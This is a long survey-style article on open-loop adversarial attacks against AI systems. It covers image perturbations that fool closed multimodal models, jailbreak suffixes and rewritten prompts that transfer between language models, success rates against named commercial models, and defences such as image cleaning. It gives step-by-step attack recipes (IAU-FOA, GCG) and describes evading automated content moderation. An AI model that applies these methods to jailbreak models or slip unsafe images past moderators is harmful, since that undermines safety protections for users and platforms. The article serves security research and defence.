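# How dangerous are open-loop attacks, crafted without any access to the target AI system?

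## What is an open-loop attack, and who has to attack that way?

In an open-loop attack on an AI system, the attacker prepares the whole attack before using it on the target model. The attacker sends the target no queries and sees none of its outputs, so they must develop the attack using other models or general knowledge of how such systems behave. In a closed-loop attack, also called an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after studying the target's responses or internals.

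The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, defines a controller as open-loop if it computes its action without measuring the output it controls. The chapter's example is a car's cruise control. At 65 mph, each degree of throttle changes the speed by 10 mph, and each 1% of slope changes it by 5 mph. An open-loop controller divides the desired speed by ten, sets the throttle to that angle and leaves it there. This works perfectly on flat road, but a car set to 65 mph does only 60 on a 1% climb. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and adjusts the throttle in proportion to the error. With the chapter's numbers, this reduces the slope's effect on the speed by a factor of 101. An open-loop controller also can't correct for errors in the engineer's measurements. If the figure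 for the throttle's effect is 10% off, the speed is 10% off too. An open-loop attacker has the same problem with any mistaken belief about the target.

Security researchers already use the term this way for physical systems. In *Exploring Adversarial Threat Models in Cyber Physical Battery Systems* (2024), an attacker tampers with a battery's input current and forges the voltage reading to hide it. If the attacker computes the forgery from an inaccurate model of the battery, the forgery doesn't cancel the disturbance, but an attacker with live voltage readings can correct the error. Self-driving researchers use the term differently. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests attacks on AI driving models, even the "open-loop" attacker queries the model repeatedly, and the term means only that the model's decisions don't steer a running simulation.

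### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Most of the theory was developed for image classifiers. A classifier *f* gives an image *x* the label *f(x)*, and the true label is *c(x)*. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, no larger than some limit ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that *f(x + δ) ≠ c(x)*. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label *ŷ* that the attacker chose in advance, so that *f(x + δ) = ŷ*.

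In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training should prevent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who hides instructions in a page, file or message that an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) reads while working for someone else. Agents are vulnerable to this because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, uses a typical set-up in which the user's request is innocent and the attacker can write the documents an agent retrieves and the outputs of its tools, but can't touch the model or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

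Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants training examples that change how a model trained on them behaves. A planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. As NIST points out, developers scrape training data from a wide range of public sources, which gives attackers many places to plant examples.

### Gradients, surrogates and success rates

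An attacker who holds a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute a gradient. For an image, the gradient shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This is harder with text because words can't be changed in tiny steps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still calls gradient attacks on language models unreliable. It reports that GCG, a well-known method from 2023, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments).

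This much traffic is much less of a problem on a surrogate model than on the target, because a surrogate is a model the attacker can use freely, such as one whose weights are public. An attack made on the surrogate has transferred if it also succeeds, unchanged, on the target. Many attackers aim at the surrogate's representation of the input, meaning the vector of internal activations that encodes it, rather than at the final answer. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the intuition that intermediate features may be more generic than outputs, so an attack on them should transfer better.

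Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@k, which *ReasonBreak* uses to score its open-loop setting, counts a success if any of *k* attempts works. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, ASR@50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An open-loop attacker can send fifty prepared messages without reading any replies, so a low ASR is less reassuring than it looks. But fifty attacks made on one surrogate may well share a flaw and fail together, in which case ASR@50 would be lower than 64%.

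### How much access the attacker has

Attackers range from those who hold the target's weights to those who have nothing from it at all.

| What the attacker gets from the target | What the attacker can do with it | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Compute gradients on the target itself | White-box |
| Outputs with scores or probabilities | Estimate gradients by watching the scores move | Black-box |
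| Final text or label only | Trial and error | Black-box |
| Outputs on harmless inputs only | Train an imitation and attack that | Black-box or transfer |
| Nothing | Use surrogates and general knowledge | Transfer, non-interactive or no-box |

Only the bottom row is open-loop. The row above it comes close. In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024), researchers sent the target up to 1,000 ordinary instructions and trained a local "mirror" model on its answers, so that they could search for jailbreaks on the mirror. The target receives no suspicious queries until the end, but the attack isn't open-loop because the attacker learns a good deal from the target's answers to the ordinary ones.

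"Black-box" causes the most confusion, because it suggests that the attacker has no access to the target. NIST allows for black-box attackers who know nothing about the system, but it describes black-box attacks on classifiers as querying the model and reading its predictions. Nasr and colleagues define two black-box settings, and both let the attacker send arbitrary inputs. So does the "strict" black-box setting of *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), where the attacker studies refusals on an unrelated open model and then tries the resulting prompts on the target, aiming to use few queries. A high success rate in a black-box study is therefore usually a closed-loop result, and it may be a poor guide to how well the same attack would work open-loop.

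"Transfer attack" is closer, but it names a method without specifying what access the attacker has to the target. Suya and colleagues use it interchangeably with "non-interactive attack". But MITRE's definition of *Black-Box Transfer*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also allows an attacker with access to the target to check whether the attack works and feed the result back into training, which makes the attack closed-loop.

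"No-box" is the strictest of these terms. Researchers trace it to *ZOO* (2017), although the attack in that paper needs queries. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a no-box attacker as someone who has no access to the target's outputs or training data, and has only some samples that the target probably classifies correctly. Every no-box attack is open-loop, but the reverse doesn't hold, because an open-loop attacker may download any public model or dataset, including ones that overlap heavily with what the target's developer used.

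### An attacker with twenty images

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, tested how far such an attacker could get with at most 20 images, from two classes, to train each surrogate. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them, and attacks made on it barely transfer. Li and colleagues instead trained auto-encoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and build an image from that code. They picked one image from each class as a prototype and trained the network to output that prototype for every image in the class, which requires it to learn to tell the classes apart. They then used the network's gradients to push an image away from its own class's prototype and towards the other's.

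They tested the altered images on eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

| Where the attacker made the altered images | Average accuracy of the eight targets (lower means a stronger attack) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 81.29% |
| Prototype auto-encoder, 20 images | 31.26% |
| Ready-made classifier, 1.2 million images (the targets' own training set) | 36.26% |

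Surrogates trained on twenty images worked slightly better than those trained on the full training set. Surrogates trained on 10 face images each cut the accuracy of Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.40%. A surrogate trained on millions of faces cut it to 14.29%.

The attacks were untargeted and needed fairly large changes to the image. Those figures allow each pixel to move by up to a tenth of its full range, which a person may well notice. When the limit was lowered from 0.1 to 0.08, Clarifai's accuracy recovered to 33.67% under the ten-image attack but only to 21.85% under the attack with millions of faces, so the better-equipped attacker kept more of the advantage. The researchers also compared versions of their method by the accuracy of the target models, feedback that a real no-box attacker wouldn't have. This can't explain much of the result, since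 the plainest version of the prototype method already lowered average accuracy to 33.94%.

Later work reduced what the attacker needs. Sun and colleagues used one image per ImageNet category and attacked only a surrogate's early layers, which are much the same whether a network trains on a few images or on millions. The average accuracy of seven target models fell to 17.37%, compared with 14.25% for a similar attack that used the complete training data. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses no surrogate and reports an average success rate of 98.13% on ten ImageNet models. All of these are untargeted attacks on image classifiers, where any mistake counts as success, a much broader goal than getting a chatbot to write one specific forbidden thing.

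### Who has to work without feedback

Outsiders have no way to query some models. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of the field's assumptions, gives the examples of hospital systems that flag staff for opening records without good reason, and of company networks that look for malware. At best, the attacker gets indirect feedback, as when malware stops sending messages back, presumably because something caught it. Published attacks often assume the attacker has much more information than this. One attack on a hospital model assumed that the attacker knew 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees twenty patients a day would observe 140 in a week.

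AI agents are a newer case. In *SEEK* (2026), a study of how to extract the private instructions of AI science agents, even an authorised user sees only the final answers, not the private prompt, the hidden reasoning, the files, or what goes into and out of the tools. Someone who plants an injection on a web page is usually not even a user. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against injection, is accordingly tested against a "realistic" attacker as well as an all-knowing adaptive one, which it treats as unlikely in practice. That may underestimate attackers when the agent is a commercial product, because they can buy a subscription and practise on it. If an injection makes the agent contact the attacker's server, the attacker also learns that it worked. The attacker has to work open-loop only if the agent is private, or if its owner has changed its instructions and tools so much that the practice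 no longer applies.

Attackers who poison training data often have to work open-loop. If an attacker plants text for developers to scrape, the target model hasn't been trained yet, so the attacker can't query it. The attacker can train small models on the same poison as surrogates and observe its effects on them.

Other attackers could query the target but don't want to be noticed. Closed-loop attacks on images send many near-identical inputs in quick succession, and *Rose-Tinted Glasses* tested how easily this can be detected. It attacked small image classifiers guarded by a detector that compared each query with the previous 50. The detector caught 59% to 93% of attacks, depending on the method and the classifier. When attackers put 35 harmless queries between rounds, it still caught at least two-thirds of them. Longer gaps let nearly all attacks through, but they required many more queries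 and a correct guess about how many past queries the detector stored. Monitoring of this sort evidently doesn't stop patient people from probing today's chatbots, since *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran two rounds of automated attacks, some months apart, through an ordinary hosted gateway.

Jailbreaks usually target public chatbots, which anyone can test. The attack on GPT-5.4 in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) needs only standard access and a single message. An attacker who works open-loop against such a target does so to save money or avoid a ban. The few documented cases suggest that attackers look for feedback first. *Rose-Tinted Glasses* examined four, and in all of them the attacker could query the model, or a copy of it, without limit. Three of the four were security researchers' findings or demonstrations, so they are thin evidence about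 criminals, but criminals have good reason to seek feedback too. By adapting their attacks, Nasr and colleagues got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, whereas the original tests had mostly reported success rates near zero.

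## Can an altered image fool a model its maker has never queried?

Transfer between models has been documented for longer with images than with any other kind of input. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial examples and found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, even those with a different number of layers or trained on different examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that transfer isn't limited to neural networks. Altered inputs also carried over to and from logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which learn in quite different ways.

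Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, transferred easily between models, but targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label, were much harder to transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a targeted attack made on one large image classifier almost never produced the chosen label on another. Optimising each image against several surrogate models at once made many more of the attacks transfer with the chosen label. Current attacks on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images as well as text, rely on the same idea and now work on most closed models that researchers have tried.

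### From one picture to another

A multimodal model usually has a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into vectors, and a connecting layer that passes those vectors to the language model. Developers of closed models keep their encoders private, but many other encoders are public. The attacks mostly use versions of CLIP, which were trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The attacker alters a picture of a dog so that several public encoders represent it as a street market, and hopes that the private encoder will too.

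The attacker starts with an original image *x*, which is what people will see, and a decoy image *t*, whose contents the target model should describe instead. They then look for a small change δ that solves this problem:

minimise Σₘ *D*ₘ( *f*ₘ(*x* + δ), *f*ₘ(*t*) ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here *f*ₘ is the *m*-th surrogate encoder and *D*ₘ is a distance between two representations, often one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, solve it with five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, the small open model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. Their attack, IAU-FOA, works roughly like this:

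1. The attacker runs the decoy through every surrogate and records its vectors.
2. They make several copies of the image under attack, some darker, some brighter and with shifted colours, and run those through the surrogates too.
3. They compute the gradient of the summed distance for each copy and average the gradients over all the copies.
4. They move every pixel value one step (1/255 of its range) in the direction that reduces the distance, and trim any change that exceeds ε.
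5. They repeat this 300 times and send the result to the target model.

The attack transfers because of the averaging. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part *s* that all encoders share and a quirk *q*ₘ of its own. The average over *M* surrogates is then *s* + (*q*₁ + … + *q*_M)/*M*, which keeps the shared part at full size. If the quirks are unrelated and about equally large, their average is only 1/√*M* the size of a single one, or 45% with five surrogates. Real surrogates are less independent than this, especially when three of the five are versions of CLIP. Averaging over transformed copies similarly weakens patterns that only work at one exact brightness or colour balance. Those patterns would be unreliable against the target, since the attacker doesn't know how its developer resizes or adjusts images before encoding them.

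The ablations, in which researchers remove one part of an attack and measure the loss, support this account. Without the brightness and colour copies, IAU-FOA's average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Removing surrogates can reduce success even more. FRA-Attack, described by Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, normally uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates. With only one, its average success across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a Gemini model fell from about 60% to 14%.

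But an attacker with one encoder can also create variety artificially. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes O-Attack, which randomly switches off parts of each encoder at every step, so that one surrogate behaves like many slightly different ones. It also penalises changes that work much better on some surrogates than on others, and uses captions to pull the image towards descriptions of the decoy and away from descriptions of the original. On six commercial models, it averaged 60.0% with one version of CLIP, 81.4% with three and only 82.2% with four. The number of surrogates therefore matters less than it seemed to in the FRA-Attack test.

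Surrogates that learned in different ways seem more useful than extra copies of CLIP. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to an older attack that used three versions of CLIP. The attack's average success rate on six open models rose from 56% to 68%. The largest gain, 23 points, was on InternVL3-78B, a much bigger model from the same family as InternVL3-1B. But success rose least on InternVL3.5-14B, from the next generation of that family, so the results don't establish that an attacker should look for a relative of the target.

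### Matching the details

Matching only the whole-image vectors of two images leaves out a lot of detail. Encoders also produce a vector for each small patch of an image, and the 2026 attacks differ mainly in how they use these patch vectors and the encoder's inner layers.

Jia and colleagues sort the patches of each image into ten clusters and pair similar clusters across the images. If a cluster, such as a stretch of empty sky, has no close match in the decoy, the attack gives it less weight, because forcing a match would mostly exploit quirks of one encoder. Without matching clusters, average success fell from 85.5% to 69.2%. They also prove that, for one small step, this pairing moves the target model further towards the decoy than matching every cluster with every other. However, the proof assumes that the target's gradients favour the same pairs as the surrogates', and they acknowledge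 that it doesn't establish this for any particular closed model.

FRA-Attack filters by frequency. It compares the fine detail in the patch vectors, where the main object tends to stand out from the background. It also smooths the pixel gradient before each step, on the theory that a surrogate's quirks are mostly fine-grained noise. The smoothing helped on GPT-5.4 (44.5% with it, 39.0% without) and Claude Opus 4.6, but hurt slightly on Gemini 3 Flash.

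Wang and colleagues' PRAF-Attack starts from a coarse version of the decoy, 56 pixels across, and adds detail at 112 and then 224 pixels. It also matches inner layers of the surrogates, choosing layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the whole ensemble's. This choice of layers makes a large difference on some targets. In a test on 100 image pairs, success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% without it.

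An attacker can also use a whole chatbot as a stand-in for the target. In the VISTA-Proxy setting of *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the attacker probes an independent open-source model but still computes every change to the image on surrogates.

None of this takes much computing power. O-Attack needs about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card. A version that averages over fewer copies takes less than a minute and a half and still reached 71.7% on the six commercial models.

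### How often it works

The four studies use nearly the same test, so their results are easy to compare. The main experiments pair 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks with 1,000 decoys from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The images are small, at 224 by 224 pixels, and ε is 16/255, so each colour value can move by about 6% of its range, compared with 10% in the twenty-image attacks described earlier. The target model writes a short description of the altered image and another of the decoy. GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of about 0.5 or more counts as success.

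In August 2026, Jia and colleagues ran this test on five closed models that were then recent. They compared IAU-FOA with the two strongest earlier attacks, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, both also from 2026:

| Target model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
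| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

These rates are high for a targeted attack by someone with no access to the model. Chance matches can't explain them, because an older attack called COA averaged 0.1% across six commercial models when run with the same decoys and judge.

The other attacks did about as well on slightly older targets. All four studies tested GPT-5.4, but they used different versions of Claude and Gemini:

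| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack | 3 | 44.5% | 76.8% (Opus 4.6) | 50.8% (3 Flash) |
| PRAF-Attack | 5 | 60.8% | 76.5% (4.7) | 70.2% (3.1) |
| IAU-FOA | 5 | 67.2% | 82.2% (Opus 4.8) | 77.6% (3.5 Flash) |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77.2% | 81.6% (4.6) | 80.9% (3.1) |

O-Attack's lead on GPT-5.4 is probably smaller than it looks. All four groups also ran M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4. Three measured 37% to 38%, while Nie and colleagues measured 46.5%, so their set-up seems to favour the attacker by several points. Their study is still the broadest, with 24 target models. O-Attack averaged 77.1% on ten frontier commercial models, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Among the other 14, Seed 2.0 was the hardest to fool. O-Attack reached 49.2% on it, while no earlier attack had got past 24%.

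Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool. OpenAI's models have mostly become harder to fool. PRAF-Attack succeeded on 92.5% of images with GPT-4o and 60.8% with GPT-5.4, and IAU-FOA did worse on all three GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5. But every attack Wang and colleagues tried, apart from two that hardly ever worked, did better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6, and IAU-FOA did slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attacks have also improved quickly. M-Attack, from 2025, succeeded only 22% to 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 in the four studies, compared with 60.8% for PRAF-Attack.

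### How much the test flatters the attacker

The studies weren't strictly open-loop. Jia and colleagues compared several settings of IAU-FOA by their success on six commercial models. Sorting patches into eight clusters instead of ten lowered success from 85.5% to 79.3%. Average success peaked at 300 optimisation steps and was three points lower at 400. A real open-loop attacker couldn't have made these comparisons, and so wouldn't have known which settings worked best.

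Tuning IAU-FOA on 100 image pairs and six target models probably didn't inflate its headline result by much. It beat MPCAttack by 16.5 points on those pairs and by 16.1 on all 1,000 pairs with the same six models. On the five newer models, which weren't used for tuning, it won by 21.5. If IAU-FOA owed its success to settings that happened to suit particular models, its lead should have shrunk on new ones.

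O-Attack may be more sensitive to the attacker's choice of settings. Its schedule for switching off parts of the encoders scored 81.4% on six commercial models, while three other schedules scored between 72.7% and 75.8%. An attacker who, without feedback, chose one of those three would have lost six to nine points. That loss is modest, and the attacker could recover some of it by tuning on open models.

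The definition of success matters more. In the judge's instructions, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Wang and colleagues recalculated their results with stricter cut-offs:

| Minimum similarity | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
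| 0.9 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

The attack usually makes the model report the decoy's main subject, but often not the other details. The 0.9 threshold in the bottom row is too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might not reach it. But an attacker who needs the model to report a particular detail, such as the number on a sign, should expect much lower success rates than the headline figures.

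The attacker also needs room to change the image. Yuan and colleagues measured average success on three closed models at different limits:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Average success of FRA-Attack |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

O-Attack holds up better at low limits, with a 47.7% success rate at 8/255 on six commercial models. The papers describe changes of 16/255 as imperceptible, which overstates how well they are hidden. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, PRAF-Attack's images averaged 0.73 against the originals. A person scrolling past may notice nothing, but might well see an odd texture when comparing the two versions side by side.

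The choice of pictures seems to matter little, so an attacker apparently doesn't have to look for a decoy that already resembles the original. Jia and colleagues found that the original and the decoy were only very slightly more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.475 against 0.466 on the commercial models.

### Reasoning doesn't help, and cleaning helps somewhat

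Reasoning before answering mostly doesn't help a model resist altered images. Yuan and colleagues ran FRA-Attack on three models with and without extended reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent benefit. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded more often at high effort (70%) than with no reasoning (64%), although a gap of that size could be chance.

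Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack takes effect before the language model starts reasoning. If the encoder has represented a picture of a dog as a street market, even careful reasoning will be about a street market. Longer reasoning can reveal contradictions, but a good attack leaves few of them.

A more direct defence is to clean the image before the model encodes it. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of doing this on six commercial models, from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.8, with 100 image pairs each:

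| Cleaning method | What it does | Average success of IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | Discards some fine detail | 80.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | Leaves fewer shades of each colour | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | Finds a smoother image close to the one received | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network | 61.8% |
| Median filter | Replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 60.5% |
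| DISCO | Predicts clean pixels from their surroundings with a neural network | 58.7% |

Even the best of these defenses stopped fewer than a third of the otherwise successful attacks. A plain median filter did nearly as well as the best neural network and needs very little compute, but it also blurs small print and other fine detail in ordinary images.

Wang and colleagues got a larger effect from DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. On four open models, DiffPure cut the average success rate of their PRAF-Attack from 88.6% to 42.7%, while JPEG compression cut it only to 70.1%. Older attacks lost proportionally more of their success under DiffPure, with M-Attack falling from 60.7% to 13.8%, so the defence looks much weaker against the attacks of 2026 than it did against those of 2025.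 Wang and colleagues say PRAF-Attack holds up better because it changes larger structures in the image, which survive cleaning better than fine noise does.

These figures may well overstate how effective the defences are. The cleaning methods are public, and neither attack used them to make its transformed copies. An attacker who expected a median filter could add filtered copies in step 2 of the recipe and optimise the image to survive filtering, without querying the target.

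### A wrong description is not obedience

Nearly all of these tests count an attack as successful if the model describes the wrong scene. The language model is working normally, but from false information about what the image shows. This result doesn't establish that the model would break its rules or carry out an instruction.

Nie and colleagues used O-Attack to alter 300 images from a standard question-answering dataset, then tested six commercial models on questions about them. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The attack wasn't optimised for any particular question, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. However, causing wrong answers is easier than achieving the goal in the main tests, because any wrong answer counts.

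Content moderation is the most worrying case tested. Models judged whether images contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking material. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models supported their verdicts with harmless descriptions, in one case of people walking near a wall, though a human viewer would still see the violence. To get a banned image past an automated moderator, an attacker only needs the model to miss the unsafe content, not to obey instructions or give a description that matches the decoy in detail.

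Text is harder to fake. PRAF-Attack struggles when the decoy is full of dense writing and the original has strong black-and-white patterns, and Yuan and colleagues say they didn't design FRA-Attack for text-heavy screenshots. It is therefore doubtful that these methods could hide a paragraph of instructions in a photograph for a closed model to read. Making a model comply with a harmful request is a different problem, because the image has to change the language model's response as well as the encoder's output. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) describes failed attempts to make such images transfer between open models.

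## Do jailbreaks made on one language model work on another?

Many jailbreaks made on one model work on another, but success depends heavily on the kind of jailbreak and on the target. In tests from 2026, attacks prepared on open models and sent unchanged to commercial ones succeeded on between 0% and about 90% of harmful requests.

Text jailbreaks come in three main kinds:

| Kind of jailbreak | How an attacker prepares it on a surrogate | What it needs from the target |
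|---|---|---|
| Optimised string: a short run of tokens, often gibberish, added to a harmful request | A search program swaps tokens until the surrogate is likely to comply | The same numerical quirks as the surrogate |
| Rewritten prompt: the request in a readable disguise, such as a role-play or a poem | The attacker, or a model working for them, writes versions and keeps those that work | Enough skill to follow the disguise, and safety training that doesn't cover it |
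| Scripted conversation: several messages fixed in advance | The attacker tries out whole conversations on the surrogate | A tendency to go along with the conversation so far |

### Optimised strings

The best-known string attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It exploits the fact that a model that begins its answer by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it. The attacker therefore looks for a suffix *s* that makes an agreeable opening as likely as possible, by minimising

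*L*(*s*) = −Σₘ Σⱼ log *p*ₘ( *y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ + *s* )

Here *x*ⱼ is a harmful request, *y*ⱼ is an opening that agrees to it, and *p*ₘ is the probability that surrogate *m* gives to that opening. The search repeats three steps:

1. For each position in the suffix, the program uses the gradient to list the 256 replacement tokens that look most likely to reduce *L*.
2. It picks 512 of these replacements at random and computes *L* exactly for each.
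3. It keeps the best one.

Adding up the loss over 25 requests makes one suffix work for many requests. Adding it up over several surrogate models should help the suffix transfer to other models, much as averaging over encoders helps altered images transfer.

In the first tests, Zou and colleagues made jailbreak suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and tried four of the suffixes on each commercial model. At least one worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM 2 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

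Longer searches didn't always help. Success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates didn't get worse. The suffix was probably overfitting to the surrogates. An open-loop attacker can't see when success starts to fall on the target, but could check for this on an open model left out of the search.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on one model each from the Gemma and Starling families. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't transfer reliably even to the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat. They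 transferred more often to models that had only learned to imitate example answers.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings, not that such strings can't exist. It fell short partly because the search often failed on the surrogate itself. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average.

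Results on newer models have mostly confirmed this. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested transferred GCG suffixes on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The suffixes succeeded 31.3% of the time on GPT-4.1, compared with 16.3% for the same requests without an attack. They never succeeded on GPT-5.

### Rewritten prompts

Lian and colleagues' own attack, the Semantic Representation Attack (SRA), also adds text to the request, but the text has to read naturally. It aims for any answer with the harmful meaning, rather than one that opens in a particular way.

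At each step, the program considers only tokens that the surrogate gives a probability above 1/τ. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than τ tokens can qualify. With τ = 20, that leaves fewer than 8,000 possible three-token additions, out of about 33 trillion for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Successful additions averaged fewer than three tokens on the ten open models where Lian and colleagues measured them.

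A version called SRA+ runs the search on Vicuna 7B and adds several tokens at a time. It succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 1.67% for plain SRA and 0% for six rival attacks. Its lead was much smaller on GPT-4.1, where it succeeded on 46.7% of requests and the best rival attack succeeded on 43.3%.

The GPT-5 figure is the best of four settings that Lian and colleagues tried on GPT-5 itself. Adding two or eight tokens at a time gave 16% to 17%, but adding one gave 1.67%. An attacker without feedback would have lost little with most of these settings, but could have picked the one that hardly works.

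A content filter around GPT-5 probably lowered the rate. Lian and colleagues write that the filter often blocked harmful answers after GPT-5 had begun producing them. But the error message they reproduce refers to the prompt, so the filter may have stopped some requests before GPT-5 saw them.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that combines readable prompts with numerical optimisation. A fine-tuned language model first writes a prompt for a given harmful topic, setting and tactic. The program then adjusts some of the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens to make the surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, more likely to agree and less likely to refuse. Finally, it turns the vectors back into text, a step that lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points in a separate test.

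JailBound succeeded on 20.8% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.9% against Gemma-3-9B, a small open model from Google. The optimisation clearly helped, because the unoptimised prompts succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Gemma. Prompts optimised on Gemma itself succeeded 52.8% of the time, only about nine percentage points more than those optimised on another model.

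Each of these figures averages two versions of the search. One favoured prompts whose effect on the surrogate was stable, and the other favoured prompts where small changes made a large difference. The stable version generally did better on the surrogate but worse on every transfer target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 16.1%, against 25.5% for the other. Wu and colleagues didn't test why. As with GCG, the attack that works best on the surrogate may not transfer best.

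Attackers can rewrite some prompts without a surrogate by relying on a general idea about how language models behave. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 jailbreak methods on ten models in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. Five of the methods need no replies from the target. One of these, CodeAttacker, disguises the request as a programming task, and it succeeded on 80% of requests to Qwen3-235B, 40% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28% to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

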